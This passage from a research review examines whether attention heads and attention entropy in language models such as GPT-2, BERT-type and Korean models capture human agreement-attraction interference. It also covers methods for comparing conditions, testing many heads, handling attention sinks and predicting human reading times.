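The attention results in the GPT-2 experiment come from head4_3, one head of one small English model. Interference also appears in a very different network with only one head, which supports the general idea. But GPT-2's other subject-verb heads respond to different kinds of distractor, and evidence from other languages and newer models is limited.

### A network with a single head

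Timkey and Linzen tested a recurrent network with a single attention head. A recurrent network is an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a summary of the text so far, called the hidden state, from each word to the next. At each word, their network combines the word's vector with the hidden state to form a query, which the head uses to gather information from all earlier words. The network then computes a new hidden state, from which it predicts the next word, and stores a key and a value for the current word. Timkey and Linzen chose a simple design that is bad at carrying information over long distances, so that the network would need its head to connect a verb with a distant subject.

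The network was trained 15 times, from different random starting weights, on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. It learned to predict the next word in every run, and in ten of them it also learned to predict each word's supertag, a detailed grammatical label that specifies what the word can combine with.

On about 17,000 subject-verb pairs from text outside the training set, the head ranked the subject first more often than chance, and the runs with supertags did so most often. Versions of the network without attention predicted words significantly worse, though they assigned supertags about as well.

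For the main experiment, Timkey and Linzen adapted sentences that Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg had tested on people in 2022. The verb does not match the subject, "drawer", in number, meaning or both. The distractor may or may not match the verb in the features where the subject does not.

| Problem with the subject | What the distractor supplies | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| number | nothing | The drawer with the handle really open |
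| number | number | The drawer with the handles really open |
| meaning | nothing | The drawer with the handle really cuts |
| meaning | meaning | The drawer with the knife really cuts |
| both | nothing | The drawer with the handle really cut |
| both | number | The drawer with the handles really cut |
| both | meaning | The drawer with the knife really cut |
| both | number and meaning | The drawer with the knives really cut |

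People memorised the verb, then read the words before it and judged whether the verb was a plausible continuation. They accepted it more often when the distractor supplied a missing feature. Number and meaning had similar effects, and when the distractor supplied both, the effect was roughly the sum of the two.

The network's head also showed interference from both features. When the subject had both problems, relative attention fell by .08 if the distractor supplied number, .05 if it supplied meaning and .11 if it supplied both. (The results table shows the changes for meaning as positive, but the text describes them as decreases.) When the subject had only one problem, the decreases were .07 for number and .03 for meaning, a significant difference that people did not show. Timkey and Linzen describe the combined effect as additive because .11 does not differ significantly from the sum,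 .13, but the difference was nearly significant (*p* = .053). Surprisal matched people better, with decreases of 0.49 for number, 0.35 for meaning and 0.88 for both.

A bigger mismatch is how little attention the subject got even when the distractor supplied nothing. The subject's share of the attention on the two nouns was only .53 to .56, while people rejected the verb 75% to 90% of the time. Timkey and Linzen found that the network often attends broadly to many earlier words, which may be useful for prediction, but this cannot fully explain the low share because relative attention ignores the weight on other words. A share of .53 to .56 means that the attention scores of the two nouns differ by only about 0.1 to 0.2, so the head barely separates subject from distractor in these sentences. A decrease of .07 is enough to give the distractor more attention than the subject.

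All eight versions contain an error, so the head may do better with subjects that fit their verbs. For the same reason, the experiment does not test the most surprising result in head4_3, the interference in grammatical sentences.

### Number in one head, meaning in another

Timkey and Linzen also ran the sentences through the four GPT-2 heads that Ryu and Lewis identified. The table shows how relative attention changed when the subject lacked one feature and the distractor had it.

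| GPT-2 head | Distractor supplies number | Distractor supplies meaning |
|---|---|---|
| head4_3 | −.09 (*p* < .001) | +.02 (*p* = .67) |
| head3_6 | .00 (*p* = .62) | −.09 (*p* = .02) |
| head6_0 | −.13 (*p* < .001) | +.01 (*p* = .87) |
| head2_9 | −.01 (*p* = .03) | .00 (*p* = .74) |

Head4_3 shows interference from number but not from meaning, and head3_6 shows the reverse. Head6_0 resembles head4_3 but has a larger effect, while head2_9 hardly responds to either feature.

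GPT-2's surprisal at the verb fell with both kinds of distractor, so the model is affected both by a noun's number and by whether the noun could plausibly cut bread. A researcher who examined only head4_3 would miss the effect of plausibility, and one who examined only head3_6 would miss the effect of number.

The procedure that selected these heads could not have revealed the difference, because in ordinary text a subject usually agrees with its verb and also makes sense with it. Timkey and Linzen point out that a head that uses only number and a head that uses only meaning can therefore both find the subject, and that they behave differently only when an experiment separates the two features. There is also no obvious way to merge the heads into one interference score, since a plain average would depend on how many heads of each kind happened to pass the selection threshold.

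The contrast between head4_3 and head3_6 is less certain than it looks. Within each head, the difference between the number effect and the meaning effect is not significant (*p* = .08 and .07). When the subject has both a number problem and a meaning problem, head3_6's meaning effect shrinks to .06 and is no longer significant (*p* = .07).

Effects of meaning are also harder to measure. Changing "handle" to "handles" alters only the ending, whereas changing "handle" to "knife" replaces the whole word, along with its frequency and other properties. Judging from its *p*-value, the estimate of head4_3's meaning effect has a margin of error of roughly .09, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Head4_3's sensitivity to number is much better established, since relative attention also fell by .11 (*p* < .001) when the subject had problems with both number and meaning.

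*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* tentatively assigns heads a wider range of roles, including attending to the subject, scanning all earlier words, attending to "and" in a compound subject, and attending mostly to the current word. The verb's form had little effect on where these heads attended, whereas in head4_3 the effect of "posters" reversed between "was" and "were". The difference may come from how the heads were selected, because heads that help to *predict* a verb act before the verb appears.

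### Four languages

*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, by Türk and Neu, extends the question to German, Russian and Turkish as well as English. Syncretism means that one word form serves several grammatical cases. In German, *die* before a plural noun can mark either a subject or an object, while *den* cannot mark a subject. Cue-based retrieval predicts that a distractor will interfere more if its form could also belong to a subject, and people show this pattern in English and German. In the Turkish sentences, the distractor is always in the genitive, and the subject's case ending varies in whether it is ambiguous. The theory predicts less interference when the subject is unambiguous, but in people the ambiguity seems to make no difference.

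Türk and Neu took sentences from earlier experiments with people. For each language, they got surprisal values from a GPT-type model and attention weights from a BERT-type model. They parsed a million sentences per language to find the layer that best tracked subjects, which was layer 6 for English, 9 for German, and 8 for Russian and Turkish. They then averaged the attention of all heads in that layer and calculated the entropy of the average.

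The table shows the effect of replacing a singular distractor with a plural one in ungrammatical sentences, with standard errors in brackets. Türk and Neu do not state the base of their logarithms, but the entropy measure they adapted is in bits.

| Language | Ambiguous case form (on the subject in Turkish, on the distractor elsewhere)? | Change in entropy | Change in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
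| English | yes | +.095 (.042) | −2.01 (0.29) |
| English | no | +.002 (.049) | −0.54 (0.24) |
| German | yes | +.007 (.017) | −0.60 (0.32) |
| German | no | +.008 (.018) | −0.66 (0.35) |
| Russian | yes | +.029 (.070) | −0.54 (0.33) |
| Russian | no | −.010 (.053) | −0.04 (0.28) |
| Turkish | yes | +.016 (.030) | −0.59 (1.23) |
| Turkish | no | +.017 (.031) | −0.69 (0.85) |

Only one of the eight entropy changes, the one for English distractors that could be subjects, is more than twice its standard error. It is still small, about 5% of the baseline entropy of 2.1. The surprisal result is clearer in English, and the expected effect on surprisal also appears in the statistical models for German and Russian.

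The English comparison has a flaw, though. Türk and Neu test the ambiguous form by comparing "The statue in the elves' garden" with "The statue in the elves' gardens", and the unambiguous form by comparing "the elf's gardens" with "the elves' gardens". In the second comparison, "gardens" already matches a plural verb in both versions, so adding another plural distractor may have little effect, whatever its case. Comparing "the elf's garden" with "the elves' garden" would avoid this, and the materials include both.

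The match with human behaviour is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. There, Türk and Neu count German as a success, but the surprisal effect was no larger for *die* than for *den*, and they later acknowledge that the models underpredict this contrast. In Turkish, the standard errors are so large that the data are consistent with both a strong effect of ambiguity and none, so they are weak evidence that ambiguity makes no difference.

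Russian is a harder test. The genitive singular *večerinki* ("of a party") has the same form as the nominative plural ("parties"), while the genitive plural has a distinct form. People make more agreement errors after the genitive singular than after the genitive plural, apparently because the singular looks like a plural subject. Surprisal did not reproduce this reversal of the usual pattern. Türk and Neu suggest that the resemblance may mislead the models less because they rely more on the rest of the sentence.

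The grammatical sentences allow a further comparison with head4_3. If a distractor that matches the verb in number raises entropy, then after a singular subject, a plural distractor should raise entropy at a plural verb and lower it at a singular one. For the ambiguous forms, only German changes in both predicted directions, and the changes are tiny (+.008 at the plural verb and −.013 at the singular verb in the statistical model). In English, entropy rose at the plural verb but did not change at the singular one. In Russian, it rose by .045 at the singular verb, where interference should have lowered it. This increase looks more like a general effect of plural nouns than interference.

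None of this directly contradicts the GPT-2 result. Averaging a layer's heads can hide what one of them does, and BERT-type models can also use the words after the verb. Since attention and surprisal come from different models, a mismatch may reflect a difference between the models rather than the measures. A direct test would be to select one head in a left-to-right model for each language and take both attention and surprisal from that model.

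### Respect instead of number in Korean

Korean has a form of agreement based on respect. The verb suffix *-si-* shows respect for the subject, so it is acceptable when a teacher closes the door but not when a child does. A noun such as "teacher" can interfere with this agreement when it is not the subject, much as a plural noun can interfere with number agreement in English.

Two Korean models, KoBERT and KoGPT-2, show this interference when they learn to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The hardest sentences have an unsuitable subject followed by a distractor that would suit the honorific verb. After the first of 30 rounds of training, KoGPT-2 classified only 52% of these correctly, compared with 98% when neither noun suited the verb. KoBERT's figures were 45% and 84%. By the last round, accuracy on the hardest sentences had risen to 73% for KoGPT-2 and 62% for KoBERT.

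Attention matched the grammatical subject only some of the time. After the first training round, KoGPT-2 gave the first noun about 88% of the attention on the two nouns, even though the second noun was the subject in most of the sentences. By the last round, that share had dropped to 29%. KoBERT split its attention almost evenly between the two nouns throughout. After training, KoGPT-2 gave more attention to the correct subject in sentences it classified correctly than in those it got wrong, but only when the subject came first. KoBERT showed no such link, though it classified about 81% of all sentences correctly.

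KoGPT-2's early preference for the first noun may have little to do with grammar, because that noun opens the sentence and the first token tends to attract attention anyway. The attention figures do not compare matching with non-matching distractors, so the evidence for interference in Korean comes from the models' judgments rather than their attention.

### Models released since 2024

Few studies have used either measure on newer models, and even fewer have used one to study subject-verb agreement in them. This is partly because researchers need access to the attention weights, which excludes models that companies offer only as a service. Psycholinguists also keep using GPT-2 because its surprisal predicts human reading times better than that of many larger models.

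The closest work on agreement is by Gidi and colleagues, who asked whether the heads that matter for verb endings in one language also matter in another. Their six models include Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2, all from 2024. Across pairs of languages whose verbs change with the subject, a head's importance in one language correlated with its importance in the other at .59 on average. In all six models, English resembled these languages more when its own verb changed, as in "she speaks", than when it did not.

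Gidi and colleagues also report that heads important in two languages distribute their attention similarly in both, with an average similarity of about .93. This is weak evidence of a shared role because they compare only three shares of attention (to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and the last dominates nearly everywhere. Even the average profiles of languages with and without agreement, which they present as a sharp contrast, have a cosine similarity of .98 (where 1 means identical proportions).

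*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) examines agreement in three Gemma models and finds one key head in each that carries the subject's number. In Gemma 2 2B, the direction that represents number in this head's output for English can also steer the model's choice of verb in Spanish. So a single head may matter a great deal for number, but the finding doesn't show whether another head handles meaning, as one does in GPT-2. It also concerns the information in the head's output, not how much attention the subject loses to a distractor.

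Takmaz and colleagues measured attention entropy in EuroLLM-9B, a recent multilingual model, and in two Dutch versions of GPT-2. Their texts test whether a story makes sense rather than whether a verb agrees with its subject. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. Readers can miss the mistake because the story has already mentioned an apple. In the comparison version, both earlier fruits are pears.

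With the apple present, entropy at "again" was higher in some heads and lower in others. The heads that changed were mostly in the later half of the medium-sized GPT-2, while EuroLLM's strongest changes were in its middle layers. Heads therefore differ in a newer model too, but this result does not show interference from a matching word, because the model has not yet received the second "apple" when it processes "again". At that point, the two versions differ only in whether the story has mentioned two kinds of fruit or one.

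Attention to target has an equivalent outside grammar. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) uses a memory task in which the model has to retrieve an item from a fixed number of steps back, and measures how much attention goes to the correct item. The best head in Qwen 2 72B gave that item 72% of its attention on average, while the best in Llama 3.1 70B gave it less than 9%. Since two models of similar size can differ this much, some models may not have a counterpart to head4_3.

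Other recent studies use entropy for different purposes. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) averages it over all heads and layers in six models and relates it to problem difficulty. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the entropy of individual heads to predict whether an answer is correct. It uses Rényi entropy, the negative logarithm of the sum of the squared weights, which gives large weights more influence. A head with weights of .10, .70, .05, .05 and .10 has a Shannon entropy of 1.46 bits but a Rényi entropy of 0.96 bits, so values of the two measures are not comparable.

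For sentences with a competing noun, the best evidence on newer models is limited to surprisal. Von der Malsburg and Padó tested eleven models, including two versions of Gemma 3, from 2025. The models behaved similarly on slogan-type sentences but diverged on relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer wants to promote", where none reproduced the human pattern. With a grammatical verb and a singular subject, a plural distractor raised surprisal in some models, lowered it in others and had no effect in the rest. The Gemma 3 models were furthest from human readers. Since even the models' outputs vary this much, head4_3's interference in relative clauses may well be specific to GPT-2.

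## Comparing the measures across conditions

Attention can differ between two sentences because the distractor matches the verb in only one of them, or for many other reasons. "Posters" is longer and rarer than "poster", "was" and "were" are different words, and a head may put more weight on the first word of one sentence than of another. A fair comparison keeps the head, subject, opening word and token count the same, and changes only the grammatical number of the distractor and the verb. These two changes can also affect attention in unrelated ways, but the four-condition design can largely cancel those effects.

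### Interference as an interaction

If plural nouns simply drew more attention than singular ones, replacing "poster" with "posters" would have the same effect before either verb. Interference predicts opposite effects, with entropy rising at "were" and falling at "was". The relevant quantity is therefore a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction:

$$\big(H_{\text{posters, were}} - H_{\text{poster, were}}\big) - \big(H_{\text{posters, was}} - H_{\text{poster, was}}\big)$$

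Any effect of the plural noun that doesn't depend on the verb appears in both brackets and cancels out, as does any effect of "were" that doesn't depend on the noun. Interference makes the interaction positive for entropy and negative for attention to target.

For example, Türk and Neu fitted a model in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*. Its coefficients give the following mean entropies for English distractors whose form could also belong to a subject.

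| | Singular distractor | Plural distractor | Change with plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular verb (grammatical) | 2.106 | 2.106 | .000 |
| Plural verb (ungrammatical) | 2.030 | 2.123 | +.093 |

The interaction is .093 − .000 = .093. Leaving aside the ambiguity of the noun's form, the model is

$$\text{entropy} = \beta_0 + \beta_G G + \beta_A A + \beta_{GA}\,GA + \text{item adjustments} + \text{error}$$

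where *G* is 1 for ungrammatical sentences and 0 for grammatical ones, and *A* is 1 for a plural distractor and 0 for a singular one. This is called treatment coding. The intercept, 2.106, is the mean for the cell where both variables are 0, and the interaction coefficient is the .093 from the table.

The other two coefficients are easy to misread. β<sub>G</sub>, −.076, is the effect of ungrammaticality on entropy only when the distractor is singular. With a plural distractor, the effect is −.076 + .093 = +.017. Coding each factor's levels as −0.5 and +0.5 would make β<sub>G</sub> the average of these two effects, about −.03, and leave the interaction at .093. Coding them as −1 and +1 would reduce the interaction coefficient to a quarter of that, .023, so a paper should state its coding.

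Ryu and Lewis compare interfering with non-interfering sentences. The difference, averaged over grammatical and ungrammatical pairs, is exactly half the interaction, or about .047 bits here if the logarithms have base 2. The two descriptions are equivalent, but neither shows whether the effect occurs at both verbs. In English, the whole effect comes from the plural verb, so the effect of the distractor should also be reported separately for each verb.

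Leaving out the grammatical sentences can reverse the conclusion. In Russian, entropy rose more at a singular verb than at a plural verb, so the interaction is negative (−.016). The small rise at the plural verb, taken alone, would look like weak interference.

Türk and Neu also vary a third factor, whether the noun's form is ambiguous. The three-way coefficient is the difference this factor makes to the two-way interaction. For English it is −.083, so the interaction for unambiguous forms is .093 − .083 = .010.

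### Pairing the items

Items differ in their nouns, verbs and baseline entropy, but each appears in all four versions, so a researcher can calculate the interaction within each item and then average over items. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the item interactions divided by the square root of the number of items. GPT-2 returns the same attention weights every time it processes a sentence, so a more precise estimate requires more items rather than repeated runs.

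A mixed-effects model does the same job more flexibly. In the notation of the R package brms, Türk and Neu fitted

`value ~ Syn * Gram * Attr + (1 + Gram * Attr || Item)`

The first part estimates the average effects of the three factors and all their interactions. The part in brackets lets each item have its own baseline, effects of grammaticality and distractor number, and interaction between the two. The double bar makes the program treat these adjustments as uncorrelated.

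Pairing can greatly affect precision, but Türk and Neu seem not to have accounted for it in their standard errors for the raw differences. For Russian entropy, the raw difference has a standard error of .070. The model's estimate of the effect is .045, with a .988 probability that the effect is positive. This implies a standard error of only about .02 if the uncertainty is roughly normal.

For an experiment like Ryu and Lewis's, which has four sentences per item and one value for each, the bracket in the formula should be `(1 + Gram + Attr || Item)`, because an item's own interaction can't be distinguished from random error. Türk and Neu have eight sentences per item in a set like the English one, which avoids this problem. But their model assumes that ambiguity has the same effect in every item. If the effect varies, the model will underestimate the uncertainty in the three-way interaction.

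### Bounded measures and effect sizes

Attention to target and relative attention lie between 0 and 1, and a change of the same size can mean different things at different points on that scale. Suppose that plural distractors have an attention score 1 higher than singular ones, whichever verb follows. This is a general preference for plurals, with no interference from number. If relative attention with a singular distractor is .95 at "was" and .60 at "were", a plural distractor lowers it to .87 and .36. Because the drops differ (.08 and .24), a standard model would find an interaction between distractor number and verb.

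The log-ratio of the two nouns' weights avoids this false result because it equals the difference between their attention scores, which falls by exactly 1 in both cases. For attention to target, *t*, the corresponding transformation is ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)). Neither works well when a weight is so close to zero that tiny changes in it greatly change the logarithm, which is another reason to report the combined weight on the nouns.

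Entropy is also bounded, between 0 and log₂ *n*. Türk and Neu assume normally distributed errors, which is reasonable if most values are well away from both limits. That assumption would be a poor choice for a head that puts nearly all its weight on one word, because its entropy would be close to 0.

A *t* value or *p* value doesn't measure the size of an effect. Dotlačil and Takmaz compared two kinds of relative clause in 24 pairs of sentences and report an entropy difference of 3.9 at the verb, with *t* = 12.8. Dividing *t* by the square root of 24 shows that the mean difference is 2.6 times the standard deviation of the differences. With 96 pairs, the same effect would give a *t* of about 26.

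The raw difference of 3.9 is also hard to interpret. With about ten tokens up to the verb, no head's entropy can exceed 3.3 bits, so no single head can show a difference that large. The figure must be a total over several heads or use a different scale. An effect in bits per head, with an interval, would be much easier to compare with other studies.

### Testing many heads

If a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 at the .05 level and none of them has an effect, about seven will still appear significant by chance. Analysing both attention to target and entropy doubles the number of tests. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .00035 for 144 tests. This limits false positives but can miss real effects, especially since heads in the same model are not independent.

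A permutation test takes these correlations into account. It randomly reverses the sign of the interaction in each item, using the same reversals for all heads, and records the largest *t* value in any head. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the maximum across 144 heads tends to be by chance. To count as significant, a head's observed *t* value has to exceed, say, 95% of those maxima.

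The other approach is to choose what to test on one set of data and test it on another. Ryu and Lewis chose head4_3 on separate text, so its results need no correction for the other 143 heads. Oh and Schuler divided their reading data into three parts, using half to fit models, a quarter to explore and a quarter for the final test. They ran six tests on the final part, although they argue that a single test there makes a correction unnecessary. Every significant result had *p* < .001 and would survive a Bonferroni correction for six tests.

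Türk and Neu also use a lenient threshold, printing a coefficient in bold if the probability that it is positive is above .89 or below .11. If there were no effects, roughly 22% of coefficients would be in bold. Of the 28 entropy coefficients in their main models, excluding intercepts, 12 are in bold, and chance alone would produce about six.

### Sentence length

Maximum entropy grows with the number of words, *n*. Dividing by log₂ *n* corrects for this if a head spreads its attention evenly, but it makes a head that always attends to the same two nouns look more focused in longer sentences. Most heads fall between these extremes, so neither raw nor normalised entropy reliably removes the effect of length.

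A better solution is to make the sentences equally long. Dotlačil and Takmaz do this by adding words at the beginning, a procedure they take from a 2025 paper by Ryu and Lewis. To compare attention at "called", they use these two openings:

- Yesterday at early afternoon, the firemen that **called** …
- Yesterday afternoon, the firemen that the residents **called** …

Each sentence has eight items before "called", counting the comma. Measuring attention at the "the" of "the residents" requires different openings, "Yesterday early afternoon" and "Yesterday very early afternoon", because the word order puts that "the" in a different position. The number of preceding items therefore matches only at the word being measured.

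Adding words has drawbacks. "Yesterday at early afternoon" is odd English, and a head might attend to the extra "at" and "early". Putting the extra words at the start at least keeps them away from the dependency, and both sentences still begin with the same token. For experimental sentences, adding words is clearly preferable to dividing by log₂ *n*. Matching is impossible in a corpus of natural text, but researchers can normalise and include sentence position in the statistical model.

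### Words that the tokenizer splits

Sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. When a word is split into several tokens, Yang and colleagues follow the same rule as Clark and colleagues, summing the attention weights to its tokens and averaging the weights from them.

The conversion from tokens to words should come before the entropy calculation. If the two pieces of "posters" each receive .20, they contribute 0.93 bits as separate tokens but only 0.53 bits as one word with a weight of .40. The extra 0.40 bits reflect how the head divides its attention within one noun, not competition between nouns. If "poster" is one token and "posters" is two, this artefact appears only in the plural conditions. It cancels in the interaction if the noun gets the same weight at both verbs, but interference means that the weights differ.

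When the word that sends the attention is split into pieces, Oh and Schuler add up the pieces' entropies, while Dotlačil and Takmaz take their mean. Adding is right for surprisal, because a word's probability is the product of its pieces' probabilities, but there is no such justification for entropy. Two pieces with a normalised entropy of .60 each would add up to 1.20, although the measure is supposed to have a maximum of 1.

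Even the mean is not ideal for agreement, because the ending that marks a verb's number may be in the last piece, which a GPT-2 head cannot attend to when it processes the earlier pieces. Verbs that are not split, like "was" and "were", do not have this problem.

### Why the first token gets so much attention

First-token attention is probably the most serious threat to a fair comparison. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave it its common name in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. To save memory, they had a model keep only the most recent tokens of a long text. On one book, this raised Llama-2-13B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens as well lowered it to 5.40. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered far more than their meaning.

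Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which forces the weights to sum to 1. When no token is relevant, the head must still distribute that weight, and the first token is a convenient place for it because every later token can attend to it.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small models and found that the preference for the first token appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. When they replaced the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1, the preference did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters, which is evidence that the softmax plays a role. They also tested GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, and counted a head as a sink if the first token's average weight exceeded .3. By this measure, 77% of heads were sinks on ordinary text and 70% on random tokens.

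The smallest GPT-2, which contains head4_3, shows the same preference. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the first token received .563 of the attention from tokens in the second half of 40-token texts, averaged across the heads in layers 4 to 11. Erasing the first token's identity only reduced this to .561. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token to mark its position, and replacing the first token's position vector with the second token's reduced the figure to .017.

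They trace the effect to a constant that each head adds to every query. This constant has an unusually large dot product with the key at the first position, so it raises the first token's score by the same amount whichever word is attending. Setting the constant to zero in every layer lowered the average weight only to .251, so other causes must contribute too.

In the latest account, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) examine why models single out the first position. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention passes on its value vector unmixed, while every later token gets a blend of several. To test whether this matters, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads that treated this token as a sink rose from about 0.1% to 74%. The share rose in all five models they tested, though only from 4% to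 15% in Mistral-7B.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama-2-7B. Blending reduces the variance of the later tokens' vectors, so the unblended first token stands out, and later layers amplify the difference. When they prevented the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a sink. It also became a sink when they increased the variance of its attention output, but not when they only made that output larger.

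These interventions are good evidence for the models tested, which all mark position by rotating queries and keys. GPT-2 marks position differently, and the explanation is at best incomplete for it. When Ran-Milo and colleagues changed the first token's position vector in GPT-2, the sink almost vanished, even though that token could still attend only to itself. They conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways.

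### What first-token attention does to a comparison

The weight on the first token can vary for reasons unrelated to the distractor:

- Text length matters. Gu and colleagues found that their sink measure tends to fall as texts get longer, and recommend comparing models at one fixed length.
- Some tokenizers add a marker at the beginning of the text. Kiya and colleagues found that 98% of heads in Mistral-7B were sinks with the marker and only 3% without it.
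- Sinks can form at different depths for different texts. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, tested 50 prompts on Qwen3, and the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 of them and at layer 7 for the other 40. They therefore compare prompts only within the same model and layer.
- Architecture matters as well. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports much less first-token attention in models that apply a gate to the output of attention, so entropies from gated and ungated models are not directly comparable.

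This can mislead. For example, the first two rows below show two ways a head might distribute its attention from the verb. The third row shows the remaining attention after leaving out "The" and rescaling.

| | The | slogan | on | the | posters | Entropy (bits) | Relative attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong first-token attention | .80 | .14 | .01 | .01 | .04 | 0.97 | .78 |
| Weaker first-token attention | .60 | .28 | .02 | .02 | .08 | 1.47 | .78 |
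| Either one, without "The" | – | .70 | .05 | .05 | .20 | 1.26 | .78 |

Between the first row and the second, only the score of "The" changes, by about 1, so the head divides its attention among the other four words in exactly the same proportions. Attention to target doubles even though the head has not become better at finding the subject, and entropy rises by half a bit even though interference has not increased.

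Real competition from "posters" has a different effect. If its score rises by 1 in the first row and nothing else changes, the weights become .75, .13, .01, .01 and .10. Entropy rises by only 0.19 bits and attention to target barely falls, but relative attention drops from .78 to .56. In this example, an irrelevant change at the first word affects entropy more than twice as much as real competition does.

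Leaving out the first token and rescaling solves the problem here by making the first two rows identical, but it also removes a real difference between them. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) summarises an account in which putting attention on the first token makes a head nearly inactive, which keeps the vectors of different words from blending too much. The head in the second row may therefore be more active than the head in the first, and the subject does get twice as much weight in its output.

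Rescaling also magnifies small differences by different amounts. It multiplies the remaining weights by 5 in the first row and by 2.5 in the second, so a shift of .01 from "slogan" to "posters" becomes .05 in the first and .025 in the second. It is safest to report entropy both with and without the first token, along with the first token's weight in each condition.

### Averaging heads can create entropy

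Some studies average over several heads, and the result can depend on whether they compute entropy before or after averaging. Suppose one head puts all its attention on the subject and another puts all of it on the distractor. Each has an entropy of 0 bits, so their average entropy is 0. But if a researcher averages the weights first, each noun gets .50 and the entropy is 1 bit, even though neither head divided its attention.

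In general, the entropy of averaged weights equals the average entropy plus a term for how much the heads disagree:

$$H(\text{average weights}) = \text{average of } H + \text{disagreement between heads}$$

The disagreement term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It ranges from 0, when all heads have the same attention weights, to log₂ of the number of heads, which is 3.58 bits for a layer of 12 heads.

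Türk and Neu's measure includes this term because they averaged the weights of a whole layer before calculating entropy, whereas Oh and Schuler calculated entropy for each head and then combined the results. Entropy calculated from averaged weights can rise even if no head has become more diffuse. If 12 heads all attend only to the subject and three of them switch completely to the distractor, the average weights on the subject and distractor change from 1 and 0 to .75 and .25. The entropy of the averaged weights rises from 0 to 0.81 bits, although each head's entropy stays at 0.

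That rise could still reflect interference, since a quarter of the heads now attend to the wrong noun. But this kind of interference differs from one head dividing its attention, and a researcher can distinguish the two only by checking the values for individual heads. The same problem arises if the researcher averages the weights over sentences before calculating entropy.

### A checklist for reporting

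- The exact model, the head and its numbering scheme, and the text used to select the head
- Which positions count: the verb itself, the first token, any start marker and any words after the verb
- The base of the logarithm, any rescaling or division, and whether averaging came before or after the entropy calculation
- The number of tokens before the verb in each condition, and the rule for split words
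- Means for all four conditions, covering attention to target, relative attention, the combined weight on the two nouns, entropy and first-token weight
- The interaction with its interval and coding, and the effect of the distractor at each verb separately
- The number of items, and how the analysis pairs their versions
- How many heads and measures the researchers tested, and how they corrected for this

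## Whether attention entropy predicts human reading times

Ryu and Lewis proposed attention entropy as a sign of interference in a model. Interference changes how long people take to read, so reading times are an independent test of the measure. If diffuse attention in a model corresponds to difficult retrieval in a reader, people should take longer to read words where entropy is high.

Long, rare and surprising words also take longer to read, so researchers start with a regression that predicts reading times from word length, frequency and usually surprisal. They then add entropy and see whether the predictions improve. They often report the effect as the extra reading time, in milliseconds, that the regression predicts when entropy rises by one standard deviation.

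Most of these studies pool many heads, so they are only indirect evidence about a single subject-verb head. If a distractor raised the entropy of head4_3 by half a bit and left GPT-2's other 143 heads unchanged, the average over all heads would rise by less than 0.004 bits. Pooled entropy could therefore predict reading times well even if head4_3's entropy did not, or the reverse.

### Relative clauses

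The clearest case for entropy comes from a pair of sentences that psycholinguists have studied for decades:

- The firemen that **called** the residents attacked the house … (subject relative)
- The firemen that the residents **called** attacked the house … (object relative)

People read "called" more slowly in the object relative. Surprisal has trouble explaining this, because "the residents" reveals the structure before the reader reaches the verb. Memory-based theories predict the difficulty at "called", where the reader has to retrieve the earlier nouns.

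In their 2022 talk, Ryu and Lewis reported that GPT-2's surprisal was about the same at the two verbs, but pooled entropy was higher at the object-relative verb. At the word "the" before "residents", the object relative had higher surprisal and lower entropy.

Word position alone could produce this entropy pattern. In the object relative, "called" is the sixth word instead of the fourth, and "the" is the fourth instead of the fifth. The maximum raw entropy increases with the number of preceding words, so entropy would tend to be higher at "called" and lower at "the" even without interference.

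Ryu and Lewis dealt with this in a 2025 journal article, *Memory for prediction*, by padding the openings to equal length, as described earlier. According to Dotlačil and Takmaz's summary of the article, entropy still predicted the difficulty at the object-relative verb, and GPT-2's surprisal still did not. This is fairly strong evidence for entropy, since the comparison involves the same verb at the same position. But people also slow down at "the residents" in the object relative, and surprisal predicts that slowdown while entropy does not.

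The 2022 talk also tests a single subject-verb head. Readers have more trouble with "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was …" than with "The worker maintained the walls fell …", although both lead them to take a noun as an object when it is the subject of the next verb. The head's entropy was higher for the harder type. Surprisal was also higher, by about 2 bits, so we can't tell from these sentences whether the head's entropy explains anything that surprisal doesn't.

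For agreement, Ryu and Lewis use the pooled measure to explain why a matching distractor does not reliably slow people down in grammatical sentences. Head4_3's entropy rises in these sentences, but pooled entropy changes relatively little. This explanation is reasonable if reading speed depends on all the heads together, but it means that their prediction about reading times no longer comes from the head where they found the interference.

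### Stories and newspaper articles

The same talk tested pooled entropy on Natural Stories, a collection of ten stories with self-paced reading times. A word's entropy predicted the reading time of the *next* word, independently of surprisal. Ryu and Lewis suggest that surprisal affects how quickly people identify a word, and entropy affects how quickly they then connect it with earlier words. Oh and Schuler describe the pooled measure as "not very strong" once the regression includes surprisal.

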